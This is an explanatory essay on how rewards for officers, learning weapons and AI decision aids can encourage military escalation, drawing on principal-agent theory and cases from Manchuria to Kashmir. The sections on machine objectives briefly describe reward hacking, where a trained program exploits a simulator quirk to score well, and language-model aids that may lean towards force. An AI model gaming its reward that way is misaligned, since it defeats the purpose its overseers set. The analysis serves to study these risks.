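# Designing rewards for military units, autonomous weapons and AI decision aids so that they do not drive escalation

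## Escalation and the rewards that reach those who use force

Reward design in armed forces means setting the rewards and penalties for whoever decides on the use of force. For people, these include promotion, medals, postings, equipment and blame. For weapons and software that learn, engineers write a numerical objective that plays a similar part. The subject draws on the economics of organisations, the study of how conflicts grow and, more recently, machine learning. The main concern is that a scheme can make firing worthwhile for whoever fires while the state, its allies and bystanders bear the consequences.

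On 18 June 2017 Lieutenant Commander Michael Tremel, a US Navy pilot, shot down a Syrian Su-22 that had just bombed Kurdish and Arab militias allied with the United States. He had first flown close over the jet and released flares to turn it away. The encounter lasted about eight minutes from detection to shot, according to Army Times' *The inside story of how a US Navy pilot shot down a Syrian jet* (2018). The Pentagon's statement, quoted in SOFREP's *US Navy pilot awarded medal for shooting down Syrian fighter jet*, called the shot collective self-defence within the rules of engagement. The next day Russia, Syria's ally, announced that it would track coalition aircraft west of the Euphrates as air targets and would stop using the "deconfliction" channel that kept the two sides' aircraft apart. Australia then suspended its air strikes in Syria, according to NPR's *Australia halts airstrikes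 in Syria after Russian military threat* (2017). The Independent's *Russia 'targeting' US jets in Syria* noted that Moscow did not go as far as saying it would shoot, and Prothom Alo's *Russia warns US after Syrian warplane downed* reported that Washington was already working to reopen the channel.

In 2018 Tremel received the Distinguished Flying Cross. Nothing suggests that he fired to win a medal, and he was protecting people under attack. But he received the credit, while every other crew in Syrian airspace faced the added danger of flying with the hotline silent.

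### How conflicts grow

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues, uses a similar definition. Whether an act is escalation depends on how the parties see it. A force can drop more bombs for weeks without anyone seeing it as escalation, then escalate sharply by using one unfamiliar weapon. So a crew cannot tell from its own action alone whether it has crossed a threshold.

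Escalation is vertical when fighting grows more intense, through new weapons or new kinds of target, and horizontal when it spreads to new places. Thailand and Cambodia went through both in 2025. On 28 May their soldiers exchanged fire for about ten minutes in a disputed border area, and one Cambodian soldier died. Khaosod English's *One killed After Thai and Cambodian Soldiers Briefly Clash* (2025) reports the Thai army's account that local commanders talked to each other and stopped the exchange. The Thai defence minister said that neither side had meant to open fire, though DW reported that each army blamed the other for the first shot. In July the conflict escalated horizontally, with fighting at eight or more places along some 270 kilometres of border, and vertically, when Thailand sent F-16s against what it described as artillery and rocket batteries, according to *At Least a Dozen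 Killed as Fighting Erupts Along Cambodia-Thailand Border*. A ceasefire ended five days of combat on 28 July. It broke down on 7 December, and within days battles had reached at least sixteen locations, as Wheeler recounts in *Ceasefire Collapses as Heavy Fighting Erupts along Cambodia-Thailand Border*. It is hard to say how much of this the May firefight caused, because closed crossings, angry speeches and a land mine that wounded Thai soldiers the day before the July fighting all came in between.

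RAND considers the vertical and horizontal labels less useful for policy than how a step came about, which seems right for designing rewards. Escalation is deliberate when a side knowingly escalates in the hope of gaining by it. Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War is a standard example. Escalation is inadvertent when a side acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalation. In 1995, NATO planners in Bosnia chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target purely because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders took the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. Escalation is accidental when nobody meant the act at all. On 24 August 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin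 the Blitz.

Unauthorised escalation is an act that a subordinate intends but the government does not. In 1982 Israel's prime minister learned from an American envoy that his army had entered Beirut. *War is Governance* (Benvenisti and Cohen, 2014) reports that the defence minister and the chief of staff had decided to defy his clear orders. RAND classes such acts as accidental escalation, together with honest misunderstandings of what the leadership wanted. This section treats them separately because a navigation error calls for better instruments and training, while a subordinate who disregards an order has motives, which may include rewards.

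Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation also need different remedies. A state can deter an opponent's deliberate step by persuading the opponent that it would do it harm or achieve nothing. Learning where the other side's thresholds lie helps to prevent inadvertent escalation, but deterrence does not, because the party taking the step does not realise that there is a choice to make. Accidents mostly start at the front line, so preventing them depends on reliable equipment, clear rules of engagement and competent crews. These remedies can also conflict. RAND warns that measures to deter a deliberate step may make accidents more likely, and that reassuring gestures may tempt an opponent by showing reluctance to fight. *Back to the Brink*, from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, observes that whatever the trigger, escalation tends to lead to more escalation, since not losing becomes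 a goal in its own right once a crisis has begun.

### Who gains, who pays and who can see

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal (a government or headquarters) delegates a decision to an agent (a commander or crew). In *Converting Tactical Action into Strategic Success by Resolving Principal-Agent Problems*, a study of patron states and their clients, Ferguson (2020) explains that principals delegate because the agent has skill or access that they lack, or because acting alone would take too much time, labour or money. The problem arises when the two want different things and the principal cannot watch the agent closely enough to notice.

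Let b be what the agent gains by firing and c what he loses; let B and C be the gain and loss to the state, including the effects of the other side's response. The agent does better by firing when b is greater than c. The government, as principal, wants him to fire when B is greater than C. A reward scheme can change only b and c, and it should make b greater than c exactly when B is greater than C. If b is greater than c but B is less than C, the scheme rewards escalation that the government would have refused. In the opposite case, soldiers hold back when their country needs them to fight.

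War makes both mismatches likely. Benvenisti and Cohen attribute this to how far ahead each person looks. A president thinks about the peace afterwards, an army commander about the campaign, and a foot soldier about surviving the current assault. Benvenisti and Cohen conclude that principals have reason to fear agents who act too aggressively, but their own material shows that the opposite can happen. In the trenches of the First World War, soldiers on both sides quietly cooperated to keep each other alive and became expert at fooling the officers who were trying to make them fight. Governments facing an election can be more short-sighted than their armies. When a weak state fights for survival, its government and army both look less far ahead, and much of their conflict of interest disappears. A reward scheme that assumes troops always want to shoot more than their government does will therefore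 fail in some wars.

Civilian leaders' distrust of the military sometimes becomes public. During the 2025 crisis, Thailand's prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, described her own military officials as "the opposite side" in a leaked call with the Cambodian strongman Hun Sen, according to The Strategist's *Thailand-Cambodia conflict*.

Any reward for results relies on reports from people with a stake in how events are interpreted. On 2 October 2026 Indian border guards shot dead two Pakistanis near the border in Punjab. Pakistani security sources said the men were unarmed civilians who had walked a few steps past a border pillar, while Indian media reported that they were suspected of trying to enter India (AP, *Indian border guards kill 2 on border with Pakistan, raising tensions*). The next day each government summoned the other's top diplomat, and India rejected Pakistan's account (AsiaOne,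 *India, Pakistan summon top diplomats over border incident*, 2026). Each government presumably learns much of what it knows from its own people at the border, who have such a stake. Benvenisti and Cohen argue that governments accept the laws of war partly because victims, neutral states and the Red Cross then bring them information about their own troops that the chain of command might never have reported.

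For people in uniform, rewards arrive by several channels:

- Promotion settles pay, standing and the next command, often years after the events that earned it.
- Medals bring honour at once, and a citation needs a deed that someone can describe.
- The tour, the fixed period in a post, determines whether the person who made a decision will still be there when its consequences arrive.
- Equipment can follow success, as when a unit earns better drones by its results, confirmed kills included.
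- Blame covers everything from a court martial to a quiet loss of reputation. It can fall on the officer who shot wrongly and also on the one who held fire while comrades died.

Each of these rewards can be given for outcomes or for conduct, a distinction Ferguson takes from the economic literature. The choice matters because most schemes that reward outcomes undervalue restraint. Three months before Tremel's shot, Russian aircraft in northern Syria mistakenly bombed Kurdish positions less than five miles from American advisers, who decided not to shoot the aircraft down. In *Keep the Spark from the Tinderbox* (Center for a New American Security, 2022), Sara Plana credits that decision with averting a crisis between two nuclear powers. But it produced no visible result, such as a downed aircraft, and nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise.

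### How a machine comes to have an objective

Many existing weapons that fire on their own follow hand-written rules and do not learn. Rewards become an issue with systems that learn their behaviour through training, above all through reinforcement learning. Engineers describe the task to be learned through states, actions and a reward function. A state is what the system can detect about its situation at one moment. In an abstract patrol game, that might be where each contact is and how it has moved. An action is a move the system can make, such as waiting, warning, withdrawing or firing. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome. Training plays the game repeatedly, usually in simulation, and adjusts the program so that moves that led to higher total rewards become more likely. The result is a learned policy, a rule that maps situations to actions.

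Formally, training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much later rewards count. Two things follow from the formula. An outcome without a term in the reward function weighs exactly nothing, however grave it is. And if the simulated game stops when the contact disappears, then a hotline that goes dead the next morning never enters the sum. The soldier's short future turns up again here, this time because somebody chose where the game should end.

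Some AI decision aids (software that assesses a situation or proposes courses of action to a human who decides) now use large language models, which get their objective less directly. A model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers then have people compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean an even chance. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, commonly with a penalty for departing too far from the original model. Developers have since added ratings by other AI systems and tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code.

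A rater who approves of a crisp, confident plan for a border crisis judges only the text and never finds out what the plan would have led to. Such a model may lean towards or away from force in a crisis, quite possibly without anyone having decided that it should. The leaning may come from the histories and novels in the training text, the raters' tastes, or the instructions of the officer using the model.

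### Officer and machine

An officer and a trained machine are comparable in how reward schemes work on them. In both cases, someone decides in advance what to reward in situations they cannot foresee, and then gets more of whatever is rewarded. An officer can also satisfy the measure without serving its purpose by writing a flattering report, and a program can do the same by exploiting a quirk of the simulator.

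Rewards affect officers and machines differently. An officer looks ahead to a promotion and can change his behaviour the day the rules change. A machine in the field has, as a rule, nothing to look forward to. Rewards shaped its behaviour during training, and rewriting the reward function changes nothing until engineers retrain the system and reissue it. A machine also does not fear for its life, which removes one of the most common reasons people fire too early. But an officer brings knowledge of the law, a conscience and some sense of what his government would say, which fill many of the gaps in a crude reward scheme, while a machine has only as much of this as its training gave it. One policy may also run on hundreds of platforms, so the same misreading of an unusual manoeuvre can occur on all of them in the same week.

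Career incentives still affect a decision when the officer is taken out of it. A programme manager may be promoted for fielding a system on time. A contractor may win its next order by scoring hits in a demonstration. A staff officer may judge it safer to accept the software's recommendation than to explain later why he overruled it. These people choose the machine's objective or act on its output, so their rewards need examining along with the machine's reward formula.

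Rewards should lead agents to defend what the government wants defended, credibly enough to deter, without causing an escalation that nobody with the authority to choose it has chosen. Applying this standard takes care, because governments sometimes deliberately delegate the decision to fire to lower levels to make a threat believable. Minimising escalation would be the wrong target, since a force that never fires cannot deter or defend. RAND treats escalation as both a tool and a danger, and Plana, writing for CNAS, accepts that civilian leaders and commanders will sometimes choose to escalate to coerce an enemy or win. She wants commanders to weigh escalation risk, meaning how likely the enemy is to respond with greater force or a wider fight and how bad that would be, alongside the risks to troops and mission that they already weigh.

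No reward scheme can settle whether the chosen policy is wise. Benvenisti and Cohen recount that before Germany began unrestricted submarine attacks on merchant shipping, the government worried that they might bring the United States into the war, while the navy played down the danger and pressed for them. The navy got its way, but Britain fought on and the United States entered the war far sooner than Berlin had expected. This would have happened even if submarine captains' rewards had matched their orders perfectly.

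## Finding out what promotion and medals reward

Armed forces publish criteria for promotion and medals, but officers learn at least as much about what is rewarded from seeing who gets them. If a colonel who ignored his orders and won is a general three years later, his juniors will probably conclude that winning matters more than following orders. Anyone who wants to know whether a force rewards escalation can start by looking up who was promoted and what they had done.

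### How to audit a promotion list

The auditor first picks a group of people who faced similar decisions, such as every captain who tracked an unidentified aircraft in one sea over five years. The group must include those who received no reward, because medal winners' records alone would be full of bold actions, and the auditor could not tell from them how people who acted boldly usually fared.

For each person, the auditor records the decision separately from its result. The record of the decision covers what the person knew, what their orders allowed and what they did, preferably drawn from logs and signals written before anyone knew the result. The result includes the other side's response. The people who grade the decisions should not know the results, because a gamble that succeeded looks wiser in hindsight than it was.

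Let P(good) be the share promoted among officers who took a given action and saw it turn out well, and P(bad) the share promoted among those who took the same action and saw it turn out badly. If the action turns out well with probability q, it gives an officer a promotion chance of

q × P(good) + (1 − q) × P(bad).

The auditor works this out for firing and for holding fire, then subtracts the second from the first. The difference is the career advantage of firing, which is often a large part of b, the agent's gain.

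The most useful question is whether the force would have rewarded the same act had it turned out badly. If officers who attacked without authority are rewarded nearly as often when the attack goes badly as when it goes well, the force is rewarding the disobedience itself, or at least tolerating it. If they are rewarded much less often when it goes badly, the force is rewarding success, and an ambitious officer will weigh his chances of success before he attacks. Success means whatever the board counts, which may include the aircraft an officer shot down but not an ally's decision to suspend its flights the next day.

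Wagstaff (2017), in *How Organizational Leaders Assess Subordinates*, did something similar for American commanders in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. For Korea and Vietnam he compared the monthly performance of divisions with the removal of their commanders, and for Korea he also looked at ties to Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the theatre. Patronage matters because dismissing a well-connected officer can hurt his superior, so an auditor who looked only at combat results would misread why someone kept his post. Wagstaff also studies subordinates' reports about one another, and notes that they may blame a colleague after a failure or try to get him dismissed to advance themselves. An auditor who interviews officers should expect the same. However, Wagstaff judges commanders by combat performance, so one who won his battles by widening the war would rate well.

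Most forces will have few cases to study. Serious incidents are rare, promotions come years later, and an officer's file covers much more than one decision. The auditor will usually have to argue from a handful of cases in which officers acted similarly but the outcomes differed.

### Why a contest for promotion rewards gambling

Suppose a board promotes everyone who scores at least 70. An officer can take a safe course that always scores 65, or a risky one that scores 80 with probability 0.3 and 40 with probability 0.7. The risky course averages 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52, so the force loses 13 points on average each time an officer chooses it. But it raises the officer's chance of promotion from 0 to 30 per cent. Even an officer who isn't reckless would choose it if he wanted the promotion and would suffer little more for scoring 40 than for scoring 65.

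His chance of promotion doesn't depend on how bad the failure is. If the risky course scores 0 when it fails, its mean drops to 24, but his chance of promotion is still 30 per cent. This matters for escalation because the wider war is one of the ways the risky course can fail.

Competition for a fixed number of posts makes things worse. Ten officers with these same two options might compete for a single vacancy, which goes to the highest score, with ties settled by lot. If the other nine play safe, an officer has a three in ten chance of winning by gambling, compared with one in ten by playing safe. If the other nine gamble, he has a one in ten chance by gambling, but only about one in 25 by playing safe, because he then wins only if all the others fail. Gambling is the better choice however many of the others gamble. All ten therefore gamble, so luck decides who is promoted and the force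 gets a mean score of 52 from each officer.

### Generals who expect to lose their command

The example takes the officer's starting position as given. *Rulers and Generals* (Kedziora and Stone, 2009) derives it from a ruler's beliefs about his general. In the paper's model, a general is either competent or incompetent, and neither he nor the ruler knows which. Conditions favour attack half the time. A competent general reads them correctly, while an incompetent one does no better than chance. The general then either attacks, which can improve or worsen the military position, or holds, which leaves it unchanged. The ruler sees what happened and decides whether to keep him or appoint the likely replacement. The general cares to some degree about the war, gains from keeping his command and is punished if he loses it.

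If the punishment is light, the general can follow his own reading of the battlefield. If it is heavy, his choice depends on how his reputation compares with his replacement's, because holding doesn't change the ruler's opinion of him. A general with the better reputation keeps his post by holding, so he never attacks, even when he thinks he should. One with the worse reputation is certain to lose his post if he holds, and only a victory can change the ruler's mind, so he attacks regardless of what he sees.

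Suppose the ruler and the general both put the chance that the general is competent at 0.4, and the general's reading of the front is unfavourable. Under the model's formula, the probability that conditions favour attack anyway is half the chance that he is incompetent, or 0.3. He will attack at those odds if dismissal would be bad enough for him. More generals end up in this position once a war starts to go badly, and Kedziora and Stone argue that one piece of bad luck can therefore lead to a run of reckless battles.

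However, a ruler and a general can both want a desperate attack. In the same model, a ruler who could see the general's information would also want to attack when close to defeat, because he would have little left to protect. An auditor who finds officers taking desperate risks in a losing war therefore needs to check whether their government would have taken the same risks before concluding that there was a conflict of interest.

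The historical support is mixed. Kedziora and Stone contrast Hitler, who punished dismissed generals unpredictably, with Churchill, whose generals could expect a safe retirement. Hitler stripped Hoepner, a tank general, of his rank, pension and decorations in the winter of 1941–42. But many of the German disasters they recount followed direct orders to stand fast, which removed the general's choice rather than distorting it. They offer Archibald Wavell, Churchill's commander in the Middle East, as evidence that a general who need not fear for his life will follow his own judgement. Wavell resisted Churchill's pressure for a long time, but he eventually gave in and launched the offensive Churchill wanted in the Libyan desert, and Churchill relieved him when it failed. They themselves call Erwin Rommel a striking counter-example, because he took enormous risks under Hitler and disobeyed orders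 without being punished for it.

Political leaders can face the same problem. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, model a public that cannot judge whether a war was sensible when its leader started it, so it decides whether to keep him based on the result. The threat of removal deters adventurous leaders, but it also means that the public will sometimes remove a leader who made the best available decision in a hard case. A leader who is losing may also keep fighting a war that a well-informed public would end, because stopping would cost him his office. Downs and Rocke call this gambling for resurrection. Their subject is chief executives, but a commander whose record depends on how his campaign ends has much the same reason to ask for one more offensive.

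Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that hidden information is not needed for this. Their leader stays in power if more than half of n supporters back him. If each does so with probability s, which rises as the war goes better, his chance of survival is roughly

Φ(√n × (s − ½)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Plotted against s, this makes an S-shaped curve. Where the curve is getting steeper, at bad outcomes, the leader gains by gambling. Where it flattens, at good outcomes, he prefers certainty. As n grows the curve approaches a single step at one half, which is the promotion board's cut-off again. Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany's decision for unrestricted submarine warfare, and they argue that its leaders knew it would probably bring the United States into the war. Benvenisti and Cohen put more weight on a navy that played the danger down.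 If Goemans and Fey are right, better reporting from the admirals would not have helped much.

### Praise and risk among German fighter pilots

The German air force of the Second World War is one of the few armed forces whose records are good enough to test whether honours change how people fight. In *Killer Incentives*, Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues (2022) compiled monthly data on 5,081 day-fighter pilots, including the aircraft each had shot down, which the air force credited only after checking witness reports. They also recorded when a pilot left the data permanently, which usually meant he had died. They studied the effects of being mentioned by name in the armed forces' daily bulletin, which went out on the radio and in the press. Only 60 fighter pilots received this honour during the war.

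The study used data on former squadron comrades of a mentioned pilot who had since moved elsewhere. Comparing his current squadron before and after the mention would have been misleading, because pilots who fly together face the same weather and enemy. Franz Doerr, for instance, was mentioned in June 1944. Walter Schuck had flown with him until October 1942 and was now in a different squadron. Schuck had been shooting down about ten aircraft a month, and in the month of Doerr's mention he shot down 30.

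One such story could be chance. For 72 mentions, Ager and colleagues found other pilots with similar recent scores whom the bulletin could have named but did not, and used those pilots' former comrades as a control group. The two groups had followed similar trends until the mention. Afterwards, the named pilots' comrades shot down about 0.3 more aircraft a month than the controls over half a year, and their monthly risk of leaving the data rose to nearly three times what it would otherwise have been. Over all periods, the risk roughly doubled.

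The effect differed by skill:

| Change after a former comrade's mention (all periods) | Lower 80% of pilots | Top 20% of pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Extra victories per month | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Monthly risk of leaving the data | 2.6 times as high | 1.8 times as high, but too imprecise to distinguish from no change |

After a comrade's mention, ordinary pilots scored about 14 extra victories for each extra pilot lost, according to a rough calculation from the sample averages. That is much worse than the group's overall average of about 50 victories per loss. The aces scored far more extra victories. Ager, Bursztyn and Voth concluded in an earlier version of the study that aces died no more often after a mention, but the published estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable increase.

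Rivalry seems to explain most of the pilots' response to a former comrade's mention. Such a mention affected a pilot's own prospects no more than any other mention did, and the analysis allowed for that general effect. Pilots also responded more when the man came from their own part of Germany, but only if they had flown with him. Surviving logbooks suggest that pilots flew more combat missions after a comrade's mention, although the clearest evidence covers only 14 men. During the Battle of Britain, the ace Werner Mölders agreed to attend three days of conferences in Berlin only if his rival Adolf Galland was grounded for as long, and Göring, who commanded the air force, consented.

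An audit should therefore cover the people who watched an award as well as the person who received it. The study is weaker evidence about escalation, because these pilots were fighting a total war in which their government wanted as many enemy aircraft shot down as possible. Mentions never gave anyone a reason to fire on a neutral. The data also leave out the many pilots who never scored a victory. Praise might push a pilot towards a dangerous interception in peacetime, but that is an inference.

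### Manchuria, the *Vincennes* and the Black Sea

Japan's Kwantung Army is the standard example of a force that learned from its promotions. In 1931 it garrisoned a leased territory in Manchuria, in north-east China, and Japan also had its own railway zone in the region. On 18 September a Japanese lieutenant set off a small explosion beside the railway near the city of Mukden. Two staff officers, Colonel Itagaki Seishirō and Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji, had planned the explosion as a pretext. The army blamed the Chinese and attacked. The cabinet in Tokyo wanted to contain the fighting, but within five months Japan held most of Manchuria.

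Nobody punished the planners. Ishiwara became chief of the operations section at the General Staff in 1935 and later a lieutenant general. Itagaki became army minister in 1938. Their commander, Honjō Shigeru, became the emperor's chief aide-de-camp and a baron. Officers had already seen the army treat an earlier plot leniently. In 1928 a Kwantung Army colonel, Kōmoto Daisaku, arranged the killing of the Manchurian warlord Zhang Zuolin. The army eased him out of active service, and he later became a director of the railway company.

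Other officers followed Ishiwara's example, to his dismay. In 1936 he travelled to Manchuria to restrain Kwantung Army officers who were pushing into Inner Mongolia. By a well-known account, Colonel Mutō Akira told him that they were only doing what he had done in 1931. When fighting broke out near Beijing the following summer, Ishiwara argued at the General Staff against sending more troops, and Mutō, by then his subordinate, told him that one of them ought to resign. Ishiwara lost the argument, and by 1938 he was commanding a minor fortress. The army had promoted him after he escalated and sidelined him after he urged restraint. Historical cases rarely allow a closer comparison, but his powerful enemies, among them the future prime minister Tōjō Hideki, may also help explain why he was sidelined.

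The closest evidence of how the army would have treated the planners if Manchuria had gone wrong comes from 1939, when Kwantung Army staff officers drove a border clash with the Soviet Union into a serious battle at Khalkhin Gol, against Tokyo's wishes, and lost it badly. The army retired the commander. Two of the staff officers most responsible, Tsuji Masanobu and Hattori Takushirō, moved to lesser posts, but within two years both were working at the General Staff in Tokyo. For them, P(bad) was not far below P(good). The army did execute the leaders of the failed coup of February 1936, as *Japan's Shōwa Restoration Movement* recounts, but they had turned their troops on the government in Tokyo, so the executions are weak evidence of how the army would have treated an officer who attacked a foreign army.

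Ishiwara might have been promoted even without the Manchuria plot, since he had finished near the top of his staff college class. More important, much of the army's leadership sympathised with the plot. If the officers really answered to the army rather than the cabinet, they had obeyed it, and the promotions worked as intended. An auditor has to establish whose wishes a reward serves before calling it a mistake.

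The case of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* is harder to interpret. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. This was a wrongful engagement, meaning an attack on something that was not hostile. The navy did not punish the captain, Will Rogers III. In 1990 he received the Legion of Merit for his two years in command, and the citation did not mention the airliner. The officer who coordinated the ship's air defence also received a medal, and his citation reportedly praised his composure and how quickly he carried out the firing procedure.

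The captain's medal does not show that the navy rewarded him for firing, because senior officers often receive such a decoration at the end of a command. The auditor needs to know how many other cruiser captains of those years got one. If nearly all did, the award shows only that shooting down the airliner did not count against Rogers at that point. He retired in 1991 without becoming an admiral, as most captains do. The air-defence officer's citation is stronger evidence, because it reportedly singled out conduct on the day of the shooting. Even so, a force may want to reward speed and composure in a crew that honestly believes it is under attack. Only about a year earlier, the navy had removed the captain of USS *Stark* for failing to defend his ship against two Iraqi missiles. Whatever the navy meant, many Iranians took the medals as a reward for killing civilians. An award can worsen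 a conflict because of how the other side interprets it, even if it never changes how either side's crews behave.

In the third case, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023. The US military said the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and one then struck its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia's defence ministry denied any contact. Three days after the interception, it announced that Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu had nominated the pilots for state awards for keeping the drone out of airspace that Russia had declared closed.

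Here the force openly praised the interception, so soon afterwards that any inquiry must have been brief. Because the ministry denied the collision, outsiders can't tell whether it was rewarding the closing of the airspace, the fuel dumping or the loss of the drone. Nor can anyone know what the pilots would have received if a fighter had also gone down. The government may have wanted this kind of flying. If so, the rewards matched its aims and the danger came from the policy. In July 2023 a flare from a Russian fighter over Syria damaged another MQ-9's propeller. That fits the findings on public honours in the study of German pilots, but it is weak evidence that the awards encouraged anyone, because Russian pilots had already been harassing American drones over Syria for months.

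### When promotion makes officers cautious

Many officers would not recognise this picture of ambitious gamblers. American officers have complained for decades about a "zero-defects" culture in which one bad report ends a career and the sensible course is to avoid anything that could go wrong. The promotion board in the earlier example would also produce this caution if its cut-off were 60 instead of 70. The safe course would then guarantee promotion, while the risky one would still give a 30 per cent chance. The officer would even turn down a course that scored 100 with probability 0.7 and 50 with probability 0.3. Its mean score would be 85, but it would cut his chance of promotion from certainty to 70 per cent.

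In *Incentive Design for Talent Discovery*, Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz (2022) model how promotion affects risk-taking across an organisation. Employees choose between a routine task with a known result and a risky one that succeeds or fails, and each privately knows how well the risky task suits him. Success raises the employer's opinion of his talent, failure lowers it, and routine work leaves it unchanged. If there are fewer posts than successes, only those who succeed are promoted, and employees take risks that are bad for the organisation. If there are enough posts for everyone who has not failed, employees stick to routine work even when the risky task is the better choice. Madsen and colleagues would therefore reward routine or unglamorous work in slow-growing organisations, where posts are scarce, and compensate people who tried something risky and failed in fast-growing ones.

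The model describes firms and assumes that employees do not otherwise care which task they do, whereas soldiers care a great deal about tasks that may kill them. But its prediction about scarce promotions fits military ranks well. The long-standing American guideline has been to promote about 80 per cent of the officers considered for major, 70 per cent for lieutenant colonel and 50 per cent for colonel, while only a few per cent of colonels become generals. Caution should therefore be most common in the middle ranks. Colonels competing to become generals have more reason to take risks, as Colombian colonels did, with terrible results, once reported enemy dead counted towards promotion.

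Besides scarcity, an officer's reputation and the visibility of results affect how much risk he takes. In Kedziora and Stone's model, a general who expects to be dismissed will attack, while one with a good reputation plays safe, even when both face the same punishment. An officer will gamble more readily if everyone hears of a success and a failure is easy to blame on the enemy. He will hold back if a failure brings an inquiry and nobody would notice a missed chance. A force can also punish officers for holding fire, which makes caution risky for them.

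The fighter pilots do not fit the cut-off model neatly. The aces already had more victories than almost anyone, so a threshold would have let them relax. Instead, their victories increased the most when a rival was praised. Rivalry has no threshold after which people can stop competing, so a force that publicly ranks people against one another can lead even those with secure careers to gamble.

The direct evidence that officers are rewarded for caution is weaker than the complaints suggest. It consists mostly of models and officers' own accounts. What looks like timidity from headquarters may also be good judgement at the front, as Churchill's generals in North Africa often insisted. Restrained and timid officers have similar records, because in both cases nothing happened. To tell them apart, the auditor has to establish what each officer knew at the time and ask whether a competent colleague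 committed to the government's interests would have acted.

The comparison is worth running separately for each rank. If a force responds to complaints of timidity by awarding more medals for boldness, majors who had been avoiding sensible risks may become somewhat braver, but the same medals will also reach colonels who already had strong reasons to gamble.

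## Setting tour lengths and handing over between units

An officer on a six-month tour may go home before anyone retaliates for what he did. Tour length therefore affects how much he loses by using force, even if promotions and medals stay the same. Each tour also ends in a handover, when a unit that knows the area leaves and the other side has to work out how the new unit will behave.

### Retaliation after the officer has left

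Suppose an officer gains 4 from a raid, and whoever holds the post when the other side retaliates loses 10. If there is a 25 per cent chance that retaliation comes before he leaves, he expects to lose 2.5, so the raid is still worth 1.5 to him and he goes ahead. If a longer tour raises the chance to 60 per cent, he expects to lose 6 and does not raid. The threshold is 40 per cent, where his expected loss equals his gain. The state loses the full 10 in every case, because it still has someone in the post after he has gone.

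His choice depends on how much of his tour is left. Suppose the retaliation is certain to come within a year and equally likely at any time in that year. If he has m months left (up to 12), the chance that it comes before he leaves is m/12, so he can expect to gain from the raid whenever he has less than 4.8 months left.

| Length of tour | When the raid pays the officer | Share of the tour |
|---|---|---|
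| 6 months | last 4.8 months | 80% |
| 12 months | last 4.8 months | 40% |
| 24 months | last 4.8 months | 20% |

Longer tours make the dangerous period rarer, but even an officer on a five-year tour has a last month. To cover that month, the force has to hold him responsible for some of what happens after he leaves. If p is the chance that retaliation arrives during his tour, and his record counts a fraction k of any cost that arrives later, he expects to bear

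10 × (p + k(1 − p)).

When p is 25 per cent, any k above 0.2 stops the raid. On his last day, when p is zero, k has to be above 0.4, so the record can miss more than half of the later cost and still deter him.

All of this depends on how long the other side takes to retaliate. If it retaliates within the hour, even an officer on a short tour faces all the consequences, and lengthening his tour changes nothing. Short tours also discourage patience, because an officer who spends months building a working relationship with the opposing commander leaves most of the benefit to his successor. The example assumes that the officer doesn't care what happens to his successor, though many officers do.

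### Testing a new battalion in Kashmir

A handover can be dangerous even if no one is thinking about when their tour will end. The unit opposite doesn't know whether the newcomers will ignore a shot, return it or call for mortars. Firing a few rounds near them is an easy way to find out, and what the unit learns stays useful for the rest of the newcomers' tour. The newcomers know this, so they have a reason to respond more forcefully than the shots warrant. Both sides may think of the exchange as a local matter while their governments see a breach of a ceasefire.

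Officers on the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, call this "testing the new boys". *Ceasefire Violations in Jammu and Kashmir* (Jacob 2017), a study for the United States Institute of Peace, drew on visits to the Indian side, formal interviews with retired officers and diplomats, and off-the-record conversations with serving officers from both countries. Retired generals on both sides described the practice, which makes their accounts somewhat more credible because their governments blame each other for nearly all the firing. Sikander Afzal, a retired Pakistani general, said that when battalions change, one side might fire close to the other to test it and show superiority. Naeem Salik, a retired Pakistani brigadier, said that the newcomers sometimes start the trouble by taking an aggressive posture and interfering with patrols.

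Ajai Shukla, a retired Indian colonel, added that a departing battalion sometimes makes a parting show of strength. The horizon example predicts this, because the battalion that fires enjoys the gesture and its successor faces the response, but pride would explain it just as well.

The most detailed case comes from Pittal, a post on the neighbouring stretch of border in Jammu. In July 2014 a battalion of India's Border Security Force had been there for ten days when, according to officers at the post, the Pakistan Rangers opposite began firing and sniping to test it. The Indians fired back, and the exchanges lasted 45 days, killing one man on each side and wounding three Indians. But the officers said the firing had several causes, and an old grievance about the post could also explain it. Pittal is less than 150 yards from the border, inside the zone where the two sides' working rules forbid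 new defences. Officers there told Jacob that they had built such defences in the past and that the Rangers had objected too late.

Testimony like this can't show how much firing results from handovers. The two governments publish yearly totals without saying where, when or why each violation happened, so Jacob also counted violations in daily newspaper reports from 2002 to 2016. The press missed most violations. For 2014, India's official count was 583 and Pakistan's was 315, while the newspaper datasets contain 30 violations for India and 51 for Pakistan. The newspaper reports also seldom give a cause beyond "unprovoked firing".

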